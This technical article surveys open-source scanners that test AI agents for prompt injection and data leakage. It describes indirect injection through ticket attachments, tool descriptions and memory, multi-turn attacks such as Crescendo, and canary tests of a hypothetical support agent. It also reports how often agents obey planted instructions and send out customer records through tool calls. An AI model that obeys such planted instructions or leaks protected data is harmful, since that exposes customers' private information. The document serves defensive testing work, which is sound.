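# Open-source scanners for injection and leakage flaws in AI agents: design, coverage and limits

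## Agents, injection and leakage: what the scanners look for

Open-source scanners for AI agents test whether an agent will follow instructions an attacker has planted or give away data it should protect. An agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by searching files, querying a database or sending a message. Some scanners attack the agent while it runs, and others read the files its developers built it from.

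The scanners test an agent deployment, which is a language model together with its instructions, tools, data, permissions and filters, as its owner has set them up for real use. For example, an online shop might build a support agent by renting a model from an AI company and writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The shop's developers give the model three tools, which read support tickets, look up customer records and send email. The lookups go through a database account whose permissions determine which customers' records the agent can reach. The developers may also put a filter in front of the model to stop suspicious messages. Changing any of these parts can open or close a security hole, even if the model stays the same.

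### One stream of text

Before each step, ordinary software combines the system prompt, the customer's ticket and any database record into a single text. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and repeats this until it produces a reply or a request to use a tool. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions. Any part of the text can affect the prediction, regardless of who wrote it.

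Engineers fixed a similar fault in older systems. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, where a whistle down the line could operate the switches until a 1980s standard moved control signals to a separate channel. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

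Developers label the parts of the text as system, user or tool output, and they train models to rank system instructions above users and to treat tool output as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much a model's internal representation of a text's source depends on those labels. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained small classifiers to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. When they ran a classifier over a conversation with the model gpt-oss-20b, it rated the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability. The figure was 83% with the labels removed. With the whole conversation labelled as user text, the classifier still gave 85% to reasoning and 2% to "user", so the text's style outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out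 secrets, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers found least confusion about the source of the text and 70% where they found most. This is a correlation, though the classifiers measure the confusion before the model produces any output.

### Injection and leakage in the support agent

In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent types instructions meant to override the agent's own instructions. A customer chatting with the support agent might claim to be a manager at head office and demand someone else's order history. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a comparison of models in customer service, includes false claims of authority, encoded or hidden instructions, and demands that the agent drop or reveal its rules.

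In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described this route when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing, and they demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat. In the shop, an attacker who has never spoken to the agent could hide instructions in a document attached to a ticket. The agent would then read the document when an employee asks it to summarise the day's tickets.

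Definitions of "prompt injection" differ. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for instructions from a third party, which excludes a customer who lies to the agent in the chat. A low "prompt injection" score therefore means little unless the reader knows which route the testers used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for direct attacks on that model and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

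Leakage means protected data leaving the agent by any route, including replies, tool calls, web requests and logs. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case very close to the shop's, in which a developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to answer customer email for a booking platform. A malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment, aiming to obtain other customers' records. *MATRA* assigns one likelihood to the agent following the instructions and another to the data leaving the agent, each based on the easiest route. Because the attack needs both steps to succeed, it takes the lower likelihood for the whole attack and multiplies it by the harm.

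The default set-up scored 9, the top of the scale. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access left the score at 9, because the email tool worked outside the sandbox and the chat program would load a link carrying the data. Only a limit on who could receive email, combined with a filter that removed links from replies, lowered the score to 3. The likelihood of injection stayed high throughout because the agent's job is to read customers' email. These scores are expert ratings on a coarse scale, not measurements, but the reasoning applies directly to the shop.

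Data can also leak without an attacker. Suppose the shop's database account can read every customer's record, although each ticket concerns one customer. Someone with a common name asks about an order, the lookup returns two people's records, and the reply quotes the wrong home address. If the software keeps one memory for all conversations, details from one ticket can also turn up in the answer to the next. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a simpler case among its test tasks, in which the agent does something reasonable, such as sending a colleague a configuration file or a debugging note, and the file happens to contain passwords. A scanner that only sends hostile messages can miss all of these leaks.

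### Why the deployment matters as much as the model

Two shops could rent the same model but give their agents different access. In the first shop, the lookup tool can open only the record of the customer who filed the ticket, and the email tool can write only to that customer. In the second, both tools are unrestricted. The same planted instruction may steer both agents, but in the first shop it can expose little beyond what the attacker already knows. David C equates the damage from a successful injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

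Attack success also varies between deployments. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed hostile content in realistic workspaces and counted an attack as successful only when the agent completed the whole harmful action. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 20% of cases through web pages, 45% through email, and 55% through skill files, which hold packaged instructions for a task. With the same model in Nanobot, a lighter agent framework, email was the most dangerous channel, at 62.5%. The overall success rate was 40.0% in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, a difference of about ten cases in 120, which is too few to rank the frameworks with confidence. The much wider gap between web pages and skill files suggests that success depends heavily on what an agent reads and how much it trusts that material.

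Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show a sharper contrast. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Models have since improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that the later model failed in none of 129 browser scenarios and had a 2.0% failure rate after 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. However, the browser result is for Anthropic's own software and may not apply when a company wraps the model in its own code and tools. Even the system prompt makes a difference, since Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai website's safety instructions than through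 the API without them.

### Scanners, benchmarks, guardrails and penetration tests

A benchmark compares models on fixed tasks. *ClawSafety*, for example, gives every model the same 120 scenarios, so the scores are comparable. A scanner looks for failures in one deployment, using tests that its user chooses to suit that deployment. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced the scanner *garak*, call it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark, because the output should vary with the context. They also hold that an agent fails only if it breaks a policy its owner has set. For example, an agent that recites its system prompt has not leaked anything if its owner already publishes that prompt.

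A guardrail is a filter around the model that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs while the agent is in use. A scanner tests whether attacks get past it, and many do. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on human staff, and input filters usually miss them. A fraudulent request to a support agent can look exactly like an honest one, and the filter often lacks the context to tell them apart. David C adds that a filter for known phrases fails because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

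In a manual penetration test, specialists attack a system by hand with its owner's permission. They can follow a hunch or combine small faults in ways that no tool has been programmed to try. They are also slow, and a model may answer the same message differently each time, so a single try proves little. When Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT, its open-source attack toolkit, it described an exercise on one of its Copilot assistants in which PyRIT generated several thousand hostile prompts and evaluated the responses in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft added that PyRIT does not replace manual work, which is still needed to find blind spots.

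### Static and dynamic scanning, and the measures of error

A dynamic scanner sends attacks to a running agent and examines what it does. To test the support agent, it would file hostile tickets and watch the replies, lookups and outgoing email. A static scanner reads the agent's files without running the agent, using fixed rules, a language model or both. It could detect that ticket text reaches a model with access to every customer record and an unrestricted email tool. In *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps*, the engineer Schneider describes a static scanner at the company Promptfoo that looks for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outside. Schneider relies on dynamic testing for attacks that need many styles or a long conversation, because code alone does not reveal them.

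Three rates recur in the evidence on these tools. In the invented example below, a static scanner reads 100 skills, 20 flawed and 80 sound, and a dynamic scanner makes 200 attacks on the support agent.

| Measure | Meaning | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real flaws that the scanner reports | 16 of 20 flawed skills | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of sound items that the scanner wrongly flags | 8 of 80 sound skills | 10% |
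| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that achieve their goal | 30 of 200 attempts | 15% |

Recall and the false positive rate measure the scanner, while the attack success rate measures the agent under a particular set of attacks. Weak attacks produce a low rate even against a weak agent. The rate also needs to be reported with the number of attempts, as the Opus 4.6 figures show.

With a false positive rate of 10%, the share of alarms that are false depends on how rare flaws are. In the example, the scanner raises 24 alarms and 16 are real. If it scanned 1,000 skills with only 20 flawed ones, it would still find 16 of those, but it would also flag 98 of the 980 sound skills, so about six alarms in seven would be false. Developers who receive too many false alarms stop reading them, so scanner makers suppress some findings. Schneider describes a recorded vulnerability in LlamaIndex,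 a library that connects models to data, where a model writes database queries and the program runs them unchecked. Promptfoo's scanner detected the pattern but suppressed the finding because many teams rely on database permissions to limit the damage. When the developers added a written instruction not to assume those permissions were in place, the scanner flagged the flaw.

### Origins of the tools

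PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts for Microsoft's AI red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Microsoft released it on 22 February 2024, and Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) reported in *PyRIT* that the company had used it in more than 100 operations. The release announcement mentioned garak, an existing open-source project. Derczynski and colleagues, at NVIDIA and elsewhere, published the garak paper later that year. They modelled garak on Nmap, a 1997 program that sends packets to computers on a network and analyses the responses. Both tools were originally developed to test models and chat systems. The garak paper explicitly leaves weak access controls to other software, so the shop's mixed-up customer records fall outside garak's scope.

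Promptfoo, a third widely used tool, came out of product development. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* traces it to Ian Webster's work at the chat company Discord, where existing security scanners did not suit AI products. Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in July 2024. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, build the technology into Frontier, its platform for company agents, and continue the open-source project. Promptfoo's code page has since listed the tool as part of OpenAI and still under the permissive MIT licence. It is unclear how widely companies use it, since OpenAI reported over a quarter of the Fortune 500, which would be at least 125 companies, while The Next Web reported 30-plus. The purchase also gave OpenAI, a leading seller of models, control of a tool that customers use to test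 and compare models, including OpenAI's own.

Scanners for skills and MCP servers followed in 2025 and 2026. A skill is an installable package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. Either can carry an attack written in ordinary English, which conventional antivirus software does not look for. Jamieson O'Reilly, security adviser to OpenClaw, called this "human-language malware" in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*. In February 2026 OpenClaw had announced a partnership with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, to examine the skills that strangers upload to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public library.

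## How scanners that attack a running agent work

A scanner that attacks an agent needs a connection to the agent, a supply of attacks and a way to recognise success. garak handles these with separate plugins, small programs that a user can swap or rewrite. When the shop's developers scan their support agent, garak reads the target's name, picks the attacks and judges to load, and opens the connection. A harness, the plugin that controls the order of events, runs the attacks in turn, and an evaluator counts the successes. PyRIT and the open-source scanner from Giskard, which also sells a larger commercial version, divide the work similarly but use other names for the parts.

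### Connecting to the target

In garak, the plugin that connects to the target is called the generator. Derczynski and colleagues define it as any object that produces text when given input, so the target can be a model on the developer's own computer, a commercial API, a web address or a Python function. The shop could test the rented model alone, but it would learn more by pointing garak at the address its customers use, because the test then includes the system prompt, tools and filter.

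A text-only connection hides much of what an agent does. If the support agent opens a customer's record and sends an email before it answers, garak receives only the answer, unless the developers' connecting code adds those actions to the text.

In Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities*, the developer wraps the agent in a function that takes a message and returns a reply. The scanner calls this function once per turn with only the newest message, so the function must pass on a conversation identifier or rebuild the earlier messages itself. Otherwise, an agent that depends on that history treats every message as the start of a new chat. An attack that builds up over several turns then becomes a series of unrelated messages, and the agent may look safer than it is.

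### Choosing probes and varying them

Each garak probe contains prompts designed to cause one kind of failure. garak 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, covering subjects from prompt injection and data leakage to invented software packages. A default scan runs every active probe, but users can limit the scan by probe name or risk category. Each probe also lists the detectors, garak's term for judges, that suit its attack.

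Buffs change a prompt before garak sends it. They can lowercase it, paraphrase it, encode it, or translate it into another language and back. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many altered inputs to see whether any break it. Because replies vary, garak sends each prompt five times by default, so a probe with 168 prompts produces 840 replies before any buff adds variants.

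*Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, a newer feature of garak, separates the way an attack is delivered from the behaviour it aims for. The delivery is a technique, such as a role-play, and the behaviour is an intent, such as handing out product keys, so one technique can serve many intents. As a baseline, the tester checks whether the model does the same thing when asked directly before attributing a failure to an attack. If the shop's agent reads out other customers' addresses on request, it has a leak that needs no attack. As of July 2026, the developers still described CAS as experimental and incomplete.

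### Fixed attacks, generated attacks and conversations

Most of garak's probes replay published attacks. Giskard's *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners* notes that these prompts do not adapt to the agent's job. Fixed prompts make two scans easier to compare, and they include attacks that the shop's own staff might never have thought of. However, Derczynski and colleagues point out that published attacks can end up in training data, so a newer model may learn to refuse those prompts but remain vulnerable to others.

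Giskard's own scanner starts from a developer's description of the application. Giskard's *How the Scan Works* gives the example of a bank's support agent, described in a sentence or two covering whom it serves, what it may do and what it must refuse. A language model turns the description into scenarios, each with an opening message or short conversation and checks that decide whether the reply is acceptable. The scanner can attack a specific rule in the description, such as never revealing another customer's order, but a description that says only "a chatbot" produces generic attacks and a shallow report.

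Generated attacks differ from one scan to the next, so a better score after a repair might come from easier attacks. Giskard therefore lets users save a set of scenarios and run it again after the repair. It also replays some fixed collections of known attacks, but these do little to test whether the agent follows its owner's particular rules.

PyRIT's simplest multi-turn attack, which Microsoft calls RedTeamingAttack, runs a loop between an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker is a language model with an objective, such as getting the support agent to disclose another customer's address. It writes a message, the target replies, and the judge, which PyRIT calls a "scorer", decides whether the reply meets the objective. The loop repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. In the shop, the attacker might begin with an ordinary question about a delivery, ask about someone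 else's order, and try a different pretext when the agent refuses.

Giskard's scanner includes two variations on this loop. Crescendo starts with broad, harmless questions and gradually narrows towards the forbidden one, so that no single message would trigger a refusal. GOAT uses an attacker model that combines several kinds of persuasion and adapts them during the conversation. If the developer declares that the agent can answer only single messages, Giskard skips both, and its report covers fewer kinds of attack.

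Developers can also train an attacker model on earlier successful attacks. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on conversations in which other models had produced unwanted output, then tested it on seven target models. It drew toxic replies from all of them, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. The targets are all old models now, and the test measured toxicity, so the rates provide little evidence about leakage from a current agent. garak stores successful attempts so that users can retrain the attacker model.

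### Judging replies and writing the report

garak's simplest detectors search a reply for particular words. They are cheap and consistent, but each one recognises only the failure its author had in mind. Others are classifiers, small models that developers have trained to recognise one type of output. A detector can also consult the outside world: to catch invented software packages, garak checks whether the package a model recommends exists in a public index.

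Giskard gives the finished conversation to a language model and asks whether the agent broke a rule. This judge can recognise a disclosure in any wording, but it misses some violations and reports others that didn't happen, and Giskard tells users to read the conversation before acting on a verdict. If an attack extracts real customer records, the scanner also sends them to whichever company runs the judge model, which is one reason to test with invented records.

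garak writes three outputs. A detailed log follows every attempt from prompt to reply to verdict, a "hit log" lists the successful attacks, and a web page summarises the scores. The summary includes the attack success rate across all replies, which can make a dangerous prompt look mild. In garak's *Reporting*, the example is a prompt that works once in five replies. The overall rate is 20%, but an attacker who can try five times needs only one success.

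garak therefore also reports hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. For a prompt with n replies, of which c were successful attacks, the standard estimator is

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages this figure over all prompts. A user who runs garak through Giskard's software loses most of this information, because Giskard requests one reply per prompt instead of five.

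The summary page also grades each result from 1 to 5, both on its own and against other recently tested systems. Comparing systems this way fits poorly with Derczynski and colleagues' view that nobody should treat garak's results as a benchmark. A support agent with an average grade relative to other systems could still expose customer records in a way its owner would never accept.

A scanner can report zero failures because no test ran. Giskard distributes a limited number of scenarios randomly across its attack types, so a type may receive none. When Giskard runs garak and a probe fails to load, the scan continues and records the probe as skipped. Scan results therefore have to show the number of completed tests beside the number of failures.

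### What changes when the target is an agent

An attack on the support agent can arrive in a ticket and cause harm through the email tool while the agent's reply looks ordinary. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced RAMPART, a framework for testing agents against such attacks. It builds on PyRIT, which Microsoft designed for security researchers exploring a finished system. Engineers use RAMPART to write repeatable tests while they are still building the agent, and can rerun them after every change.

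Microsoft's *XPIA* describes how RAMPART runs such a test. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. RAMPART first places hostile content where the agent will read it, such as a mailbox or document store, and waits for the system to index it. It then sends the agent a harmless request that should make it read the content. If the request were hostile too, it would be unclear which text had caused a failure. An evaluator checks each turn for the forbidden outcome. Afterwards, RAMPART removes the planted content, even if the test has crashed.

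The other tools work similarly. Promptfoo generates a web page to suit the target, such as a travel blog for a travel assistant, hides an instruction in it and asks the agent to summarise the page. PyRIT's demonstration in Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow* uploads a file to cloud storage, has a model summarise it and searches the summary for a harmless marker phrase. A summary that merely reports what the file contains could include the phrase and be wrongly counted as a successful attack.

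Checking actions avoids this problem if the scanner can see them. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* distinguishes three levels of visibility. At the lowest, the connecting code returns only the agent's reply. At the next, it also returns tool calls, and at the highest, it adds side effects, such as a web request that was sent. A tool call records what the agent requested, which is not always what happened. The email tool might reject an address, or a program might contact a server that wasn't named in the call.

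At the lowest level, where only the agent's replies are visible, RAMPART's check for tool calls always comes back negative because it has nothing to inspect. RAMPART therefore changes a "safe" verdict on an indirect injection test to "undetermined". It does not make this correction when tool calls are visible but side effects are not, so an agent can still receive a "safe" verdict when data has left through a side effect.

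The tester must also return the agent to its starting state between runs. If a hostile ticket stays in the queue, the next run may read two hostile tickets and fail because of the old one. If the agent has saved a note that the sender is suspicious, the next run may look safer than a first encounter. Starting a new conversation clears the chat history but may leave the ticket queue, database, outbox and long-term memory as they were. RAMPART's example code saves a file's original content and restores it after the test, and the shop would need to do the same for every system its agent can change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* lists tracking an agent's state among PyRIT's limitations.

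Because an agent may behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. Microsoft's example sets the minimum at 80%. At that threshold, an agent that emailed out a customer's record in one of five runs would pass, so a shop testing for that leak would want a stricter threshold and more runs.

### garak's agent_breaker

garak has a probe called agent_breaker that goes after an agent's tools. It begins with a file that lists the agent's purpose and tools. If the list is empty, the probe asks the agent what tools it has, and a second language model, the attacker, turns the answer into a list. The attacker then works out what each tool does, looks for weaknesses in that function and writes an attack to exploit one. After a failure it reads the earlier attempts and replies, then writes an improved attack. The probe stops when an attack succeeds.

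For the support agent, the attacker would test the ticket reader, the customer lookup and the email sender separately. It might try to make the lookup open a record unrelated to the current customer, or make the email sender write to an outsider. With the default limit of five attempts per tool, it would make at most 15 attempts. Asking the agent to list its tools is convenient, but the attacker would never test a tool that the agent left out.

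garak classes the probe as multi-turn, but each attempt starts a new conversation with the agent. The attacker remembers what happened and the agent should not. This tests whether an attacker can learn by trial and error, which differs from wearing an agent down in one long chat. It also means that changes outside the conversation, such as an altered customer record, can carry over from one attempt to the next unless the developers undo them.

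The matching detector uses a language model to judge the agent's text reply, with the targeted tool, the suspected weakness and the attack as context. garak counts a full or partial success if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, 0.7 by default. The attacker and the detector both use gpt-oss-120b by default, and the detector normally reuses the probe's earlier verdict, so a success is not checked again. More importantly, the verdict depends on what the agent writes. The support agent could claim to have sent an email without calling the tool, or send one without mentioning it.

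A default garak scan leaves out the agent_breaker probe because garak's developers mark it as inactive. Users have to request it by name. Giskard's software skips inactive garak probes even when a user requests them, so a team that runs garak through it would not get this test.

### A canary test of the support agent

A canary is a unique fake secret that a tester plants so that its appearance elsewhere proves a leak. 이령's *What an AI agent leak looks like* describes a small scanner that plants one in a demonstration agent and sends it hostile messages. With a Gemini model, the agent leaked 5% of the time when bluntly told to ignore its instructions, and every time when the request was disguised as a routine formatting task. The same formatting requests worked 10% of the time with GPT-3.5 and never with Grok-3. The scanner checks replies only one at a time and looks for text shaped like a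 password or access key, so it can mistake a dummy key for a real one. Searching for the exact canary avoids that mistake but can miss a copy that the agent has shortened or encoded.

To test the support agent, the shop's developers would make a copy of the system with invented customers and an email tool that delivers only to a server they control. They would put the canary in one customer's delivery address. A unique, made-up street name would work better than a string that looks like a password, since the agent may guard passwords more carefully than addresses. A different canary in the system prompt would let them tell which source had leaked.

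Next, they would file a ticket in which a second invented customer asks about a late parcel. An attached document would instruct the agent to look up the test customer and send the details to an outside address. Once the ticket system had processed the attachment, they would use an employee's test account to send the agent a benign request to summarise the day's tickets.

The scanner would check whether the agent looked up the test customer and, separately, whether the canary appeared somewhere it did not belong. The lookup would suggest that the agent followed the planted instruction, because no legitimate ticket concerns that person. A misplaced canary would show that data leaked. Before the next run, the developers would delete the ticket, clear the agent's memory and outbox, restore the customer's record and insert a new canary. If an old canary turned up later, it would show that the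 reset had failed.

They would also need a control run with the same ticket and document but without the hostile instruction. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) similarly compared attack prompts with prompts that kept the task but removed the explicit request to disclose data. Only the attack prompts led to high leakage through tool inputs and returned results. If the shop's control run leaked as often as the hostile one, the developers should look first at how the agent normally handles records.

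Suppose they run the hostile test 20 times. The agent opens the test customer's record in seven runs. In five of those, it also calls the email tool with the canary in the message, and a filter blocks one of the five emails. None of the 20 replies to the employee contains the canary. A scanner that reads only the chat would report an attack success rate of 0%, one that reads the tool calls would report 25%, and one that checks the mail server would report 20%. The seven lookups also show that the agent at least partly obeyed the planted instruction in 35% of runs, although the data left in only four.

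### Where the canary can surface

| Place | Chat window | Tool logs | Network logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the employee | Yes | No | Only on the connection to the chat program |
| Result of the customer lookup | No | Yes, if they keep results | Only if the lookup crosses the monitored network |
| Outgoing email | No | Yes, in the tool's input | Yes, if the monitor can read the message |
| Web request made by a tool | No | Yes, if they keep the full address | Yes, if the monitor can read the request |
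| Link or image that the chat program loads by itself | Only in the raw text of the reply | No | Yes, if the monitor covers the employee's computer |
| The agent's long-term memory | Only if a later reply repeats it | Yes, if the agent saves memories with a tool | Usually not |
| Debug and error logs | No | No | Only if the software sends these logs elsewhere |
| Text sent to the company that runs the model | No | No | Yes, if the monitor can read it |

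*AgentLeak* (2026) tested other agents in 100 scenarios for each of five models and found large differences between these channels. Agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, but almost none appeared in replies to the user. Logs contained sensitive data more often still, because agents mentioned it in their written reasoning even when they did not pass it to a tool. In over 65% of scenarios, data leaked through tool inputs or logs but not through the reply.

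Those rates do not transfer directly to the shop, where some tools need personal data. The email tool, for example, needs a customer's address to send a reply. A useful rule for the support agent would specify what data each tool may receive and whom that data may be about. The test customer's canary in another customer's email would then count as a leak, but a customer's own address would not.

Tool logs may also omit a request that a program makes on its own, or an image that the employee's chat window loads from an address containing the canary. *Silent Egress* (2026) used observed network traffic as ground truth and showed that agents could leak sensitive information through tool calls, which a check of their written output would miss. The shop therefore has to monitor network traffic on both the machine that runs the agent and the one that displays its replies.

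Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary network log shows where data went but not what it contained. The developers could route the test system's traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, or host the hostile address on a server they control and read what arrives there. They would also have to allow for the rented model, because each time the agent opens the test customer's record, its software sends the record to the model's provider in the next prompt. A scanner that treated every outgoing copy of the canary as a leak would therefore flag all seven lookups, including the three in which no email got out.

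## What the published test suites cover and leave out

A scanner's documentation and code show which attacks it attempts. They are weak evidence of which flaws it finds, because a listed test may use attacks that fail against current models or may score the outcome incorrectly. They are more useful for finding gaps, since a scanner will rarely report a flaw that none of its tests cover.

The table below compares seven tools. Besides garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, it includes Augustus (2026), from the security firm Praetorian, and the 0DIN Scanner, which Mozilla's AI security team built on garak. The last two, perfecxion-ai's *AI Agent Scanner* and AgentSeal, are smaller projects. PyRIT's version and date come from Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*.

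Most rows describe ways an attack can reach an agent. A retrieved document is a page or file the agent looks up, and a tool result is any other tool output, such as a database record. The last row covers leakage, specifically whether one customer can access another's data.

"Covered" means the documentation describes ready-made tests. "Partly" means the tests only imitate the route, reach only some of it, or need the tester to supply an essential piece. "Absent" means the documentation lists no such test, though a user could often write one. "Remote" tests need the maker's servers, and "paid" tests require a licence fee.

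| Route | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | Augustus | 0DIN Scanner | AI Agent Scanner | AgentSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 0.18.0, undated | 1.1.0, September 2026 | Undated list of 157 plugins | 0.14.8, July 2026 | First release, March 2026 | 1.1.0, undated | Undated list of 311 probes |
| User message | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
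| Retrieved document | Partly | Covered | Covered, remote | Partly | Unclear | Absent | Partly, more if paid |
| Tool result | Absent | Partly | Covered, remote | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Tool description | Absent | Absent | Covered, remote | Covered | Absent | Absent | Paid |
| Memory | Absent | Absent | Partly, remote | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Image or file | Partly | Partly | Partly | Covered | Unclear | Absent | Paid |
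| Several turns | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Absent | Covered |
| Another customer's data | Absent | Partly | Covered | Absent | Absent | Covered | Absent |

All seven tools test what a user types. Only Promptfoo has a test for memory, and that test needs Promptfoo's servers. Three entries for the 0DIN Scanner are unclear because its documentation does not name the garak probes the scanner includes.

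### Different tests behind the same label

garak tests indirect injection by building one long prompt. The prompt contains a request to summarise, some harmless text such as a financial report, and a planted instruction to output a particular phrase. garak then searches the reply for the phrase. This shows whether a model obeys instructions inside a document, but the shop's own document store and search software play no part in the test.

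With Promptfoo's *Indirect Prompt Injection Plugin*, the developer names one variable in the prompt that a stranger could control. In its example, the variable is the user's name, which the software inserts into the system prompt. A shop could test the text of a customer's ticket this way. If the developers forgot that customers also choose their own display names, the plugin would not test that field.

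PyRIT comes closer to a real attack because it plants hostile content for the target to read. Besides the summarising test described earlier, it includes a demonstration, Microsoft's *2. Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)*, that targets a recruiting system that compares résumés with a job's requirements. For products that PyRIT cannot operate by itself, Microsoft's *pyrit executor workflow* describes a version that pauses while a person triggers the product and pastes its output into the console, so the judge receives only what the person pasted.

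A planted document has no effect unless the agent reads it. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection and adds only the best matches to the prompt. The small open-source tool raginject puts a hostile document in the real collection, asks a question and checks whether the search returned the document. In its example report, the search returned 19 of 52 planted documents, and the model followed the instructions in 11 of those. The attack worked in 21% of all attempts and in 58% of those where the search returned the document.

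raginject leaves documents the model did not read out of its score. Counting the 33 unread documents as successful defences would make the system appear to resist 79% of attacks, although the model resisted only 42% of the documents it read. Many documents can go unread. In a collection of 3,914 pages, a hostile copy of a real page reached the top four results only about half the time.

Augustus gained most of its agent tests in July 2026. Praetorian's *Augustus* (2026) describes 14 new probes for manipulating tool use and eight that try to make a model choose the wrong tool, including through hostile tool descriptions. It also describes 13 new image probes, five PDF probes and one that hides new operating rules in material such as internal memos. Augustus sends its tool definitions to the model through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere. A shop that rents its model could therefore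 test how the model treats a hostile tool description, but the test would not cover the shop's own tools or permissions.

Promptfoo's *Memory Poisoning Plugin* sends an agent three messages. The first gives it something to remember, the second is meant to corrupt that memory, and the third is a question whose answer depends on it. A judge checks whether the answer reflects the original memory or the corrupted one. The test can show that a later message overrides an earlier one in the same session, but not whether a false note saved during one customer's conversation affects the next customer, which is the greater danger for a shop that uses the agent.

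Several scanners have a "memory" feature that stores information for the scanner's own use and does not test what the agent remembers. The Cloud Security Alliance lists memory among PyRIT's components, but this is the toolkit's record of its tests. Augustus has an option called scan memory that carries successful tactics from one probe to the next.

AI Agent Scanner, a small project, covers leaks of another customer's data better than some large projects do. It tests for leakage between tenants (separate customers of the same system), although it omits most other leakage routes. Promptfoo has one test for information passing between unrelated sessions and another for users opening records that belong to someone else. PyRIT can test for the same leak if the tester writes it as an objective. garak has no dedicated test, though its optional agent_breaker probe might find such a leak while attacking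 a lookup tool.

### Why probe counts mislead

Augustus's documentation lists more than 210 probes for Augustus, more than 160 for garak, and 119 plugins plus 36 strategies for Promptfoo. The comparison is out of date, since garak now has more than 190 probes and Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins. The counts also use different units, since one garak probe can contain over a hundred prompts, while a Promptfoo plugin generates as many tests as the user requests.

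Many of the published tests are unrelated to injection or leakage. Only 58 of Promptfoo's 157 plugins are in its security category, and the rest cover topics such as bias, brand reputation and financial advice. Even among the 58, one checks whether a pharmacy assistant recognises dangerous drug combinations, and two are bundles that run coding-agent tests already on the list.

A test suite can also reach a large count by rewording one attack. A garak probe built around facts about the Eiffel Tower has three opening requests, two wordings of the planted instruction, four kinds of separator and five target phrases, which makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations before garak rearranges the surrounding facts. These variations are useful because one wording may work where another fails. But all 120 test only whether text inside a prompt can make the model output a phrase, not whether it can make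 an agent send an email.

ZeroLeaks, a small scanner, advertises more than 15 attack categories but has only two scan modes, one for extracting the system prompt and one for injecting instructions. Most of the categories are styles of persuasion or disguise, such as role-play, false authority and encoded text.

AI Agent Scanner has more than 70 attack prompts in seven categories, all for direct injection. According to its documentation, it does not yet cover indirect injection, described there as the leading real-world attack route of 2025. Other gaps listed there are MCP servers, poisoned document collections, images and PDFs. An agent could therefore pass all of the scanner's injection tests and still obey any instruction in a support ticket's attachment.

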